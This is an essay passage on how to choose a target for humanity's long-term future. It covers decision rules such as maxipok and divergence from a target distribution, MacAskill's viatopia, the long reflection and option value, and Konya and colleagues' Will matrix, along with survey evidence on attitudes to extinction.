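Which action is better depends on where we draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable futures. If mediocre survival is acceptable, action A gives a 0.81 probability of success and B gives 0.72, the same as doing nothing. If only flourishing is acceptable, B is better, with a probability of 0.40 to A's 0.36. Maxipok is a version of this rule that accepts every future without an existential catastrophe. Once we have drawn the line, differences in value between futures on the same side of it don't affect the choice. Changing the value of tyranny from −20 to −400 has no effect,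 and neither does making the flourishing future twice as good. Attitudes to risk don't matter either, because there are only two grades of outcome and everyone prefers a higher probability of the better one.

The rule makes the problem of tiny probabilities worse, even though no future can be worth more than "acceptable". Under the rule, if mosquito nets don't affect humanity's chance of reaching the target, a donation that raises that chance by one in a million billion is better than using nets to save ten children, or even ten million. The rule is therefore more useful for comparing ways of making civilisation safer than for deciding how much other good to give up for safety.

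### Matching a target distribution

Konya and colleagues' definition of an alignment target as a distribution of futures suggests a different aim. We could choose a target distribution Q and try to make the actual distribution P as close to it as possible. A common measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*f*) × log[P(*f*) / Q(*f*)]

The divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Control engineers minimise it to steer systems. For example, the method in *Advanced control strategies for stochastic systems using PDF optimisation* (2026) does this to make a system's states and control signals follow a desired distribution.

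To find out what the rule rewards, we can split the logarithm in two:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*f*) log P(*f*) − Σ P(*f*) log Q(*f*)

The first sum is minus the *entropy* of P, which measures how spread out P is. The second sum is the expectation of log Q. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

(expectation of log Q) + (entropy of P)

The first part is expected value, with log Q(*f*) as the value of each future. Maximising it alone would put all the probability on the future with the highest Q. The entropy term prevents this by favouring distributions that are more spread out. If we start from ordinary values and make Q(*f*) proportional to e^(V(*f*)/*τ*), the rule maximises expected value plus *τ* times the entropy. Here *τ* sets how much value we would give up to make history less predictable. Few people want unpredictability for its own sake, so most would want *τ* to be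 zero, which leaves only expected value.

The rule also gets some easy cases wrong. Suppose there are only two futures, extinction and survival, and the target gives extinction a probability of 1% because that seems realistic. If the actual probability is 1%, the divergence is zero. Removing all risk of extinction raises the divergence to 0.0101 (using natural logarithms), so the rule counts this as worse. A 2% risk has a divergence of 0.0039, so it also ranks above no risk.

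Giving extinction a target probability of zero would not fix this. The divergence of any distribution with some chance of extinction would then be infinite, because calculating it requires dividing by zero. Every distribution that humanity can achieve has some such chance, so the rule would rank them all as equally bad, even if one had half the extinction risk of another.

With targets between these extremes, the ranking can depend on details of the target that nobody has good reason to choose one way or the other. In the four-future example, a target of 0.01 for extinction, 0.01 for tyranny, 0.18 for mediocre survival and 0.80 for flourishing gives a divergence of 0.79 for the baseline, 0.55 for action A and 0.67 for action B, so A is best. If 0.09 of the target moves from mediocre survival to extinction, the divergences become 0.61 for the baseline, 0.63 for A and 0.43 for B, so B is best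 and A is worse than doing nothing.

Swapping P and Q in the formula helps in one case. If the target puts all its probability on flourishing, KL(Q‖P) is −log P(flourishing), so minimising it maximises the probability of flourishing. But if the target includes a 1% chance of extinction, the swapped formula makes a world with no chance of extinction infinitely bad. Other measures avoid the infinities. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability you would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It still ranks a 1% risk of extinction above no risk if the target is 1%. Any measure of distance will do so, because the target is at distance zero from itself.

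### When should the target be a distribution?

Aiming at a single future would avoid these problems, but it isn't practical, because any particular future has almost no chance of happening. People can aim at a single number instead, such as the average global temperature, but an average can leave out what matters. For example, an agent with the power to change the climate might aim only to make the expected global temperature equal to its pre-industrial level. It could toss a coin to choose between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. If one would be as far below the pre-industrial temperature as the other would be above it, the agent would meet its goal, even though either outcome would be terrible.

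A set of acceptable outcomes handles this much better. If the goal is to maximise the probability that the temperature ends up within half a degree of the old level, the coin toss scores zero. A target distribution concentrated around the old temperature would also rule out the coin toss, but the agent would have to reproduce the target's exact spread, so an agent that could hold the climate perfectly steady would have to add random variation.

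A literal target distribution does make sense when people care about how the probabilities are divided, as in the earlier case of two peoples with incompatible hopes. If they want equal chances, as people do when they settle a dispute by drawing lots, then 50–50 is better than 60–40 in either direction, and a distribution suits them better the closer it is to that target.

People can also want variety within a single future, for example a world in which some communities are traditional and others experimental. This is a preference about what one future contains, rather than about how probability is distributed across possible futures. If there were a half chance that everyone is traditional and a half chance that everyone is experimental, the proportions would be right on average, but neither future would contain the variety people wanted.

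Most numerical targets for risk are upper limits. A government that sets a target of 1% for the chance of some disaster would be happier with 0.5%. We can express this by accepting every distribution in which the probability is at most 1%, and then using another rule, such as expected value, to choose among them. If no available action brings the risk down to 1%, we can't use the limit to choose an action, and we have to decide how much a reduction from 3% to 2% is worth.

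## Can a target be chosen before anyone knows which future is best?

Expected value and the other rules for comparing distributions can't be applied until somebody has said which futures are good. People disagree about that, and confident people have often been badly wrong. Aristotle thought harder about ethics than almost anyone of his time, and he still concluded that slavery was justified because some people couldn't live well without it. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints an interview in which William MacAskill gives this example. He thinks people today are probably making equally serious mistakes without knowing what they are.

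In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill compares three ways to steer without knowing which future is best. His immediate concern is the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at everything, but the same problem applies to any large and lasting decision.

### Utopianism, protopianism and viatopia

*Utopianism* means working out what an ideal society would be and trying to build it. MacAskill objects that this has a bad record, even leaving aside the atrocities committed in its name. Many ideal societies, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, now look dystopian, and each generation was wrong in ways its descendants found obvious. We should expect our own designs to be no better. This argument depends on later generations knowing better than earlier ones, rather than just having different tastes. But someone who doubts that they do has little reason to prefer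 this generation's utopia to any other's.

The opposite approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without any picture of where society should end up. The philosopher Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly later named it *protopianism*. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but he thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive together. For example, speeding up AI could cure diseases and make everyone rich sooner, while slowing it down could help us gain wisdom and security. Either would address something urgent, and people who look only at the near term may take the quick win even if it makes the long run worse. The newsletter version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, compares protopianism to a hill-climbing algorithm, which always takes whatever small step leads upwards and so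 may stop at the top of a small hill instead of reaching a higher one.

MacAskill's own proposal is *viatopia*, a stage from which society has a good chance of reaching a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, a teenager with no idea what career she wants can still see that a good education will help. The philosopher John Rawls called things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought, *primary goods*. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, and his provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. The list also includes conditions that would help a society steer. Many futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments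 should win out over time. Decision procedures should help people get what they value, and nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily.

A footnote in the newsletter version defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed *best feasible* future. That future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. In the earlier four-future example, flourishing is worth 100 and the baseline 38.4, so that society falls short of the required 50. Removing all risk of extinction would raise its expected value only to 48. Moving 0.15 of probability from mediocre survival to flourishing instead would raise it to 50.4, which is just enough.

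A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction would meet this definition, though few people would call it well placed. MacAskill offers an alternative for people who don't think value can be measured on a scale. It requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This version excludes the society with even odds, and it fits his list better.

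A commenter on the forum version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* suggested that competitive markets might be a viatopia. Governments would prevent monopolies and tax harmful side effects, and a good future would emerge without anyone designing it. Another commenter replied that economic theory supports a much weaker conclusion. Without market failures, a market reaches a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses, but a world of bliss for one person and misery for eight billion can meet that condition. A good outcome might require enormous redistribution beforehand, and the first commenter agreed that redistribution was important.

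### How narrow is the target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that hardly any of the futures in which humanity survives are close to the best possible, unless people make a serious effort to find out what is best and bring it about. If most of these futures were close to the best, there would be little need for viatopia, and solving problems one at a time would probably be enough.

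They call a future *near-best*, or a eutopia, if it has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and *mostly great* if it has at least 50%. They define these percentages by gambles, with extinction worth 0 and a best feasible future worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction, and 0.1 if a guarantee of it is as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

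On this scale, it is far from obvious that the target is narrow. MacAskill and finm (2025), in their summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, admit that their intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace over a 10% chance of the very best future and a 90% chance of extinction. They argue that these intuitions are mistaken.

One of their arguments starts with today's world, which is already a catastrophe according to many moral views, though for different reasons. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, environmentalists to the destruction of ecosystems, and many religious people to the number of people who follow the wrong faith or none. These views can't all be right, but if any of them is, the world is losing a large part of its possible value and most people haven't noticed.

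Wealth and freedom wouldn't necessarily correct such errors, and often no option is safe on every reasonable view. If total well-being is what counts, a small population with wonderful lives would miss nearly all the value the future could have. If only well-being above some critical level counts, a vast population with mildly happy lives could be worse than no population at all. A rich society might treat digital minds as property and wrong them terribly, or give them the vote and soon see human values outvoted. It might fill space with blissful machines that have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a disaster on some theories of well-being and close to ideal on others.

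If the value of the future is the product of several such factors, one bad mistake is enough to lose most of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by drawing each factor at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, the 75th-percentile future 0.034, and the 99.9th-percentile future about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible value, only about 1.5% of futures are mostly great.

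These numbers depend on the factors being independent. If a single cause, such as how well a society reasons about values, set all five at the same level, the average would rise to 0.17 and about 13% of futures would be mostly great, even though no factor had improved on average. Perfecting one factor while leaving the others independent would raise the average only to 0.06. This is a good argument for viatopia if wisdom about one moral question carries over to others.

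Carl Shulman, commenting on the summary, thinks the model gives people less to aim for than it seems to. If there are very many factors, society will still get most of them wrong after any improvement, and going from a ten-billionth of the best future's value to a billionth is a small gain. He would rather protect the worlds where people reliably get things right through wisdom and bargaining. MacAskill replied that Shulman's point holds if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five.

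Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that a narrow target can still be likely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Engineers could see whether a machine flew, but a society that has missed most of what was possible may get no such signal, because its people can be perfectly content. Measuring every future against the best one can also mislead. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that it makes a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best sound barren, when that future could be far better than the present world.

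### The best case for a wide target

Most of the theories of value that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider make the target narrow. If value is proportional to the resources that people use well, a perfect society filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Some other theories put a ceiling on value but count good and bad things separately. On a natural version of these, using one part in 10²² of all resources for something bad is enough to stop the future from being mostly great.

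The target is wide if value depends only on the difference humanity makes, has a fairly low ceiling, and is calculated by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. The future with a hundred billion happy people would then already be close to the ceiling, as would countless others. This theory agrees with most people's intuitions about the gamble, which is some reason to accept it. But suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly balance a million galaxies of joy. Adding one utopia around a single star would then turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one, which seems absurd.

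A commenter on the summary, OscarD, avoids this result by multiplying average well-being by a function of population that levels off, so one more happy solar system adds almost no value. MacAskill agrees that this solves the problem and credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with the idea, but he objects that the value of adding a happy life would depend on how many unrelated people exist elsewhere. He adds that near-term extinction would probably look desirable, because the view limits how good a future can be but not how bad.

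Caution is another reason to treat the target as wide. Someone who dislikes risk may refuse to gamble on the best feasible future, even if they think it would be vastly better than the guaranteed one. If they square probabilities, as in the earlier example of risk-weighted expected utility, they value a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction at a quarter of the best, so they would prefer any guaranteed future worth more than that. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale assumes standard expected utility, so a refusal on that scale could reflect either this caution or a belief that the best and guaranteed futures are close in value. A cautious person could accept everything Moorhouse and MacAskill write about moral catastrophe and still be satisfied with many more futures than those two would.

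People who are unsure which theory is right must also decide how to compare the theories, and that decision can change which option looks best. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with a bold one. The safe option has a 90% chance of the happy hundred billion, a 5% chance of a eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold one has a 70% chance of a eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If we give the gap between extinction and the best future the same weight under every theory, the safe option is clearly better. If we instead compare the theories in pairs, matching them wherever they seem to agree, the bold option is better. There is no settled way to choose between these methods.

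### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for a viatopia is the *long reflection*, which predates the term. Toby Ord and MacAskill have both promoted this idea of a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and takes its time to work out what is worth doing. *What is existential security?* quotes the three stages Ord sets out in his book *The Precipice*: humanity first reaches existential security, then reflects, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. Ord thinks humanity could move on without a complete answer, as long as it is confident enough in the broad shape of its aim before each step that might be irreversible.

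The proposed lengths vary widely. Hanson (2021) quotes Ord's figure of "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill's of perhaps a million years. MacAskill has also pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, a short delay for a civilisation that might last for billions. He now thinks the process might not take very long with the help of superintelligence.

It isn't clear who would take part. A reader of MichaelA's collection points out that plenty of people have no interest in moral philosophy and would hate having to do it. MichaelA doubts that everyone would need to, since many could contribute just by keeping the economy going. Ord's model is the Renaissance, when intellectual projects went on for centuries alongside ordinary life. MacAskill would have AI systems do much of the philosophy and offer people arguments and new experiences, but humans would make the judgements, at least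 for a long time. He thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it.

Interviewer Arden Koehler asked Ord whether all this might just turn into politics. Ord agreed that today's political debate is far below the necessary standard. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, and a truce between tired opponents wouldn't count.

A long reflection would also need protection from people who don't want to wait. Ord wants it to be slow and difficult to make choices that close off many others, for example by requiring a delay or a large supermajority, as constitutions do. He wouldn't forbid such choices completely, because people might one day discover good reasons for them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a way of making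 decisions and left room to experiment.

MichaelA's reader suspects that only a totalitarian world government could enforce such a pause. MichaelA replies that people would only have to prevent actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes, and that humanity would probably have learned how to do this by the time it had made itself safe. This only partly answers the worry, because institutions that can catch someone building a plague may have no good reason to stop a peaceful group from leaving for another star, even if the group would permanently decide how that star is used. An authority could also be too cautious. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* looks at how people might implement the idea badly, in ways its proponents did not intend. Because inventions cannot be uninvented, a strict ban on irreversible decisions could stop almost everything new.

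The stages may not be possible in that order. *Long reflection* attributes this criticism to Hanson and to Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Nearly eliminating existential risk will almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions people were supposed to reflect on first. Ord recognises the tension and answers that locking in a few constraints can prevent much more lock-in later. But a world authority strong enough to stop every engineered plague would be a very large constraint. *The Choice Transition* places the long reflection after some person or group has become able to steer the world. If that is right, the struggle over who steers will come before the reflection meant to guide them.

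### When is waiting worth it?

Suppose humanity is choosing between two futures, one with a vast number of simple, blissful minds and one with fewer people leading rich and varied lives. One is worth 100 and the other 20, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Choosing one now has an expected value of 60. Giving half the resources to each would be worth 60 for certain if value is proportional to resources, so a cautious person would prefer to split them.

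Now suppose people can wait. There is a probability *c* that a catastrophe worth 0 happens first. If it doesn't, there is a probability *q* that they learn which future is better, and otherwise they still have to guess. Waiting is worth

(1 − *c*) × [*q* × 100 + (1 − *q*) × 60] = (1 − *c*) × (60 + 40*q*)

The 40*q* is the *option value*, the benefit of still being able to choose when better information arrives. If *q* is 0.5, waiting is worth 80(1 − *c*), which is better than choosing now if *c* is below 25%. If *q* is only 0.05, waiting is better only if *c* is below about 3%.

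If reflection takes 10,000 years and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% per century, *c* is about 10%. With *q* at 0.5, waiting is then worth 72. At a risk of 1% per century, *c* is 63% and waiting is worth only 29, less than half as much as guessing now. Ord and MacAskill therefore have good reason to put security first. But the calculation assumes that choosing now would end the danger. If humanity would face the same risk either way, the risk is no argument against waiting.

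The lost time hardly matters by comparison. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, so a delay of 10,000 years is only as bad as a thousandth of a percentage point of added risk.

Waiting is also worth much less if the two futures are close in value. If the worse one were worth 95, choosing now would be worth 97.5, and waiting would justify at most a 2.5% risk, even if it were certain to reveal which future is better. The case for a long delay therefore depends on the narrow-target argument. If nearly all likely futures were almost as good as the best, humanity could pick one now.

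One reader of the newsletter version would prefer never to choose, and wants a viatopia "all the way down", a society that always treats its answers as provisional. In the example, such a society would get the value of life during the wait instead of the 100 or the 20. If that value were more than 60, there would be no hurry to choose, and if it were close to 100, there would be no reason ever to stop waiting.

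### Who chooses after the wait?

So far we have assumed that people who learn the answer will act on it. Let *p* be the probability that those in charge after the wait pick the better future, for whatever reason. Waiting is worth (1 − *c*) × (20 + 80*p*). Even with no risk of catastrophe, this beats guessing now only if *p* is more than one half. Waiting could also let someone much worse take over. In the earlier case with *q* at 0.5, a 5% chance of a tyranny worth −400 would reduce the value of waiting from 80 to 56.

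Lukas Gloor makes a similar objection in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, which MichaelA quotes. If careful, compassionate people who are willing to change their minds end up in control, they will have avoided most of the worst futures. Those futures are more likely if events get out of control and such people never gain power. Leaving the hard moral questions to our descendants therefore helps least in the most dangerous scenarios. Gloor still gives option value some weight, because later generations will know more and may notice considerations nobody has thought of yet.

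MacAskill's remedy is to spread power widely. He told Wiblin that a single ruler would probably have the wrong values, and would be less likely to improve them because people reflect better when others can push back. But he admits that the opposite view isn't crazy. If many groups can build something catastrophic, having fewer of them may be safer. Concentrating power could therefore lower both *c* and *p*. Suppose it cut *c* from 20% to 5% and *p* from 0.8 to 0.6. The value of waiting would fall from about 67 to 65, so spreading power would be slightly better. If *p* fell only to 0.65, the value would rise to 68, and concentrating power would be slightly better. Nobody can estimate *c* and *p* precisely enough to settle the question this way.

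### Is a procedure for reflection neutral?

The choice of how to reflect favours some conclusions over others. Moorhouse and MacAskill include the wrong reflective process in their list of ways to lose most of the future's value. They also worry that a society obsessed with avoiding moral error could become so meddling and paranoid that it stifled the openness it needed. MacAskill hopes to commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, knowledge and empathy. But someone who believes that God has already revealed how to live may not want a society that keeps reopening the question, and their community might dissolve long before the reflection ended.

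In the philosopher Robert Nozick's *meta-utopia*, many communities would pursue their own ideals, anyone could leave, and no community could impose its ideal on the others. This looks more neutral, but a way of life that depends on most of its members staying would be at a disadvantage from the start. MacAskill once proposed something similar, in which the best societies would win out over time because people freely chose them, but people also move for money or entertainment.

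Some critics question whether anyone has the right to set up such a process. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) complains that MacAskill and his movement claim the authority to legislate for humanity without its consent, and notes that most of his own examples of long-lasting values came from conquest. This criticism is less damaging to viatopia, which is meant to fix a procedure and leave the values open, but the procedure would still bind people who never agreed to it. One reader of the newsletter version of MacAskill's essay doubts that its "we" could agree on anything significant, including where to begin.

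### Does "keep options open" tell anyone what to do?

The commenter who proposed markets also asked for cases in which protopianism and viatopianism recommend different actions. Protopians, who solve problems one at a time, already work for abundance, knowledge, peace and safety. MacAskill's question about whether to speed up or slow down AI doesn't obviously separate the two approaches, because his list includes both abundance and low catastrophic risk but no way to weigh them against each other.

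Keeping as many options open as possible isn't a good target either. A constitution that allows a hundred kinds of tyranny leaves more futures possible than one that forbids them all, and Ord points out that some options, such as deliberate extinction, would destroy all the others. Anyone who wants to preserve options has to judge which ones might prove valuable. That takes some knowledge of what is good, though much less than designing a utopia would.

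The two approaches differ over permanent solutions to urgent problems. Suppose several countries are close to war over claims to nearby stars. A protopian might welcome a treaty that divided the stars permanently, because it would prevent the war. A viatopian would accept some extra danger of war to have a treaty that expired after fifty years or could be reopened by a large majority. If one division of the stars is worth 100 and another is worth 20, and there is an even chance of learning which is better within those fifty years, up to a 25% risk of catastrophe would be acceptable. If the divisions are worth 100 and 95, the limit is about 1.3%, and the permanent treaty is probably the better choice.

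## Could humanity's expressed preferences set the target?

A society that keeps its options open still has to choose among them eventually, and in the meantime somebody has to decide which risks it takes. An obvious way to make both decisions is to ask people what they want. The fullest proposal for doing so, *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya and colleagues), argues that any system powerful enough to affect all of humanity should aim at what humanity wills.

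### The argument from agency

By humanity's *agency* they mean its ability to choose the future it wants for itself. Their argument has six steps:

1. Humanity should keep and expand its agency.
2. Governments, firms and other powerful systems shape the future, each with its own target.
3. Whoever chooses a single target for all these systems therefore chooses what will probably become humanity's future.
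4. So humanity itself should choose that target.
5. The will of humanity is the distribution of futures that people want enough to act on, which is what humanity would pursue if it had the power.
6. Making this will the target therefore lets humanity choose, while any other target risks overriding it.

They don't defend the first premise, and they write that the paper is probably not for readers who think humanity should eventually hand over to superior artificial minds. Someone could also reject the premise because they care more about how well the future goes than about who chose it.

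The last step has a gap, because getting what you want is different from choosing it. If a mayor cancels an election and builds the park that residents would have voted for, the residents get what they wanted without having chosen it. The argument therefore supports letting people decide. It doesn't support a system that works out people's wishes and acts on them, unless people stay in control of that system.

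The fifth step treats humanity as a single chooser, although people's wills conflict. Konya and colleagues accept that something has to combine these wills but don't specify what. Co-author Aviv Ovadya warned in a statement he added to the paper that its language could wrongly imply that humanity has one coherent set of goals.

### A matrix of people and statements

Konya and colleagues take their idea of will from Thomas Hobbes, who described it as the last desire or aversion a person has before acting. They extend it from single acts to the whole future, defining a person's will as their considered preference between possible futures, provided it is strong enough to make them act voluntarily. What someone picks while mindlessly scrolling through a feed doesn't count. The will of humanity is the set of the wills of everyone alive.

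To make this usable by a computer, they propose a *Will matrix*, with a row for each person and a column for each item. An item is anything that describes a feature of a possible future, such as a sentence, a passage of scripture or a virtual tour of a planned city. Each cell contains a score for how well the item fits that person's will. Each item also has a score for how well it fits each possible future. To find how well a future suits a person, you multiply the two scores for each item and add up the results.

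Here is a made-up example with three people and two statements. In future X, nobody goes hungry but every border is closed, so X scores 1 on the first statement and −1 on the second. In future Y, the borders are open and hunger stays as it is, so Y scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

| | "Nobody goes hungry" | "Anyone may live in any country" | Fit with X | Fit with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
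| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Chloe | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **1.5** | **1** |

X wins if we add up the three people's scores. But suppose we add a third statement, "No country turns migrants away", and all three people rate it as they rated the second. Y then wins by 2 to 0.5, although nobody has changed their mind. The result depends on which statements are in the matrix and how often the same idea appears. Konya and colleagues would choose questions that draw out statements as different as possible, which should help, but someone still has to decide when two statements are different enough to count separately.

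### The decision rule and what it needs

To choose an action, Konya and colleagues put the matrix into the rule described earlier, which maximises expected fit:

*a*\* = the action *a* that maximises Σ over later times *t* of Σ over states *s* of P(*s* at *t* | *a*) × φ(*s*, *w*)

Here *w* is the will of humanity now, and φ measures how well a state of the universe fits it. If history never ends, this sum can be infinite. An action that leads to a fit of 0.9 forever would then score the same as one that leads to a fit of 0.1 forever. A variant in the paper's appendix avoids this by giving later times less weight, but even a small discount removes most of the far future's weight. At 1% a year, what happens in a thousand years counts about 1/23,000 as much as what happens now.

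Anyone following the rule needs five abilities, which Konya and colleagues illustrate with the United Nations:

- **Sensing the will.** The UN learns what its members want from their diplomats in the General Assembly, and sometimes talks to local populations directly.
- **Listing possible actions.** Bodies such as the Economic and Social Council identify policies and programmes the UN could adopt.
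- **Predicting their effects.** The same bodies commission studies of what each policy would do.
- **Assessing the fit.** They compare the predicted results with what the members want, and make recommendations.
- **Executing the choice.** The General Assembly and the Security Council decide, and the Secretariat helps to carry out the decision.

The UN is already weak at the first of these because diplomats speak for governments, some of which nobody elected, and the General Assembly gives a country of ten thousand people the same vote as one of more than a billion. Prediction is even harder when the aim is to steer the far future, for the reasons we discussed earlier.

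The UN tried to hear from people more directly in 2020, when its mission in Libya used Remesh as part of an effort to end the fighting. On Remesh, large groups answer questions and vote on each other's answers. Military leaders from the two sides agreed on a ceasefire a week after the first of these dialogues. But they were already negotiating, so the timing is weak evidence that the dialogue helped. Konya's job at Remesh is another reason for caution. The case does show that an institution can consult people on both sides of a war while it is still deciding what to do.

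According to Konya and colleagues, sensing people's will takes more than asking them what they want. People have to act deliberately and voluntarily, and they and the organisers must share an understanding of how the action will affect the future. An election meets this standard, and an online vote could too if participants knew who would use the results and how, but an ordinary opinion poll usually doesn't.

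### How much of the matrix could people fill in?

Konya and colleagues estimate that if every person on Earth contributed one statement and then spent a year without sleep judging statements at ten seconds each, they would fill 0.04% of the matrix of every person's judgment of every statement.

The paper's arithmetic is right. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, enough for 3.15 million judgements at ten seconds each. Eight billion people would produce eight billion statements, so a person judging nonstop for a year would get through 0.039% of them. Judging them all would take each person about 2,500 years, which fits the paper's figure of more than 30 lifetimes. At a more realistic hour a year, each person would judge 360 statements, or about 0.0000045% of the total. Adding people makes the problem worse, because each new person brings a statement that everyone else would have to judge.

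Most of the eight billion statements would surely repeat one another, so nobody needs a full matrix. Konya and colleagues hope to predict the missing cells, much as a film site predicts a user's ratings from the ratings of people with similar tastes. They cite early experiments suggesting that a fixed number of votes per person might be enough, however large the matrix grows. To check the predictions, they would hide some real votes and compare them with the model's predictions. They would also let people inspect the votes predicted for them.

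These checks can show that the model predicts well on the kinds of statement people have already voted on, but not that it predicts well for futures nobody has thought about yet, where steering would rely on it most. A predicted vote also isn't a voluntary act. If 99.96% of the matrix consists of predictions, the target is mostly a prediction of what people want, and the argument from agency gives it much less support.

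### Statements that unite and statements that divide

Some statements matter more than others. Konya and colleagues expect practically everyone to accept "humans don't all die next year", but people will disagree about whether Nigeria or China should have the largest economy in ten years. Two statements, such as "Alice marries Bob" and "Bob marries Carol", can also conflict because of what particular people want.

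The widely accepted statements are the obvious place to start, since acting on them overrides almost nobody. A legislature that can pass only a few laws a year might look for these first. But they mostly rule futures out, and many futures remain. Knowing that everyone wants humanity to survive doesn't settle the choice between action A in the four-future example, which makes extinction less likely, and action B, which makes survival better. To choose, we would need to know how much people care about each, and they may well disagree about that. Konya and colleagues also point out that agreement shows which actions are safely acceptable but not where the acceptable ones end. Finding that boundary requires asking about divisive cases too.

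### What people say about extinction

Opinion surveys give some idea of what a matrix would contain, though they don't measure will in the paper's strict sense. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. They then tested a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

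Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because only the death of everyone ends humanity's future. Someone who agrees finds extinction *uniquely* bad. The researchers asked 1,251 people in the UK, 855 in the US, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Different participants saw different versions of the question.

| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
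|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Humanity reaches a utopia unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share of those who gave the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.*

The utopia version describes a different future, so it makes sense for people to answer it differently. They seem to care how good survival would be, as most of the philosophers we have discussed do. The effect of the reminder is more troubling. Participants could have worked out for themselves that humanity could recover if some people survived and would have no future if nobody did, yet being told this doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues warn against treating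 the plain answers as people's considered views, and found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit. This suggests that more thought might change many answers, although people who score well on such tests may differ in other ways.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 185 Americans in 2022 and 143 Chinese people in 2023, who were asked whether extinction would be good, bad or neither. In the US, 69% answered "bad" and 6% "good", and in China the figures were 70% and 9%. In a second US sample of 251 people, 66% called extinction within the next hundred years bad. These are clear majorities, but about a quarter of people were neutral, so support for survival is less unanimous than Konya and colleagues' example suggests. Part of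 the reason may be that extinction "next year" threatens everyone now alive, while extinction over a century might happen gradually.

The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%, though this difference was not statistically significant. Asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median American participant said 30% and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

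Other answers conflicted with these. In the 2022 US sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. But 71% said the probability of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate for that to be so. Those shares add up to 134%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a third of the sample contradicted themselves. When the second US sample ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

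Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment, half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which they would put preventing it first from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't raise the priority they gave extinction relative to other issues. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value didn't change priorities either. But the control groups in the two experiments leaned in opposite directions, one slightly towards preventing extinction and the other slightly towards the competing issues, although both used the same seven-point scale and the same five issues.

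A Will matrix needs a number for each person's view of extinction, and these studies suggest that many people's views aren't settled. Averaging each person's answers to differently worded questions would make the number less dependent on any single wording, but it would still depend on how many of the questions mentioned the long term.

### What futures do people say they want?

There is less evidence about which futures people would choose if humanity survives. *Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]* criticizes existing studies for mostly using small, unrepresentative samples. It recommends large cross-national surveys that vary the framing and include arguments, to test how fragile people's preferences are.

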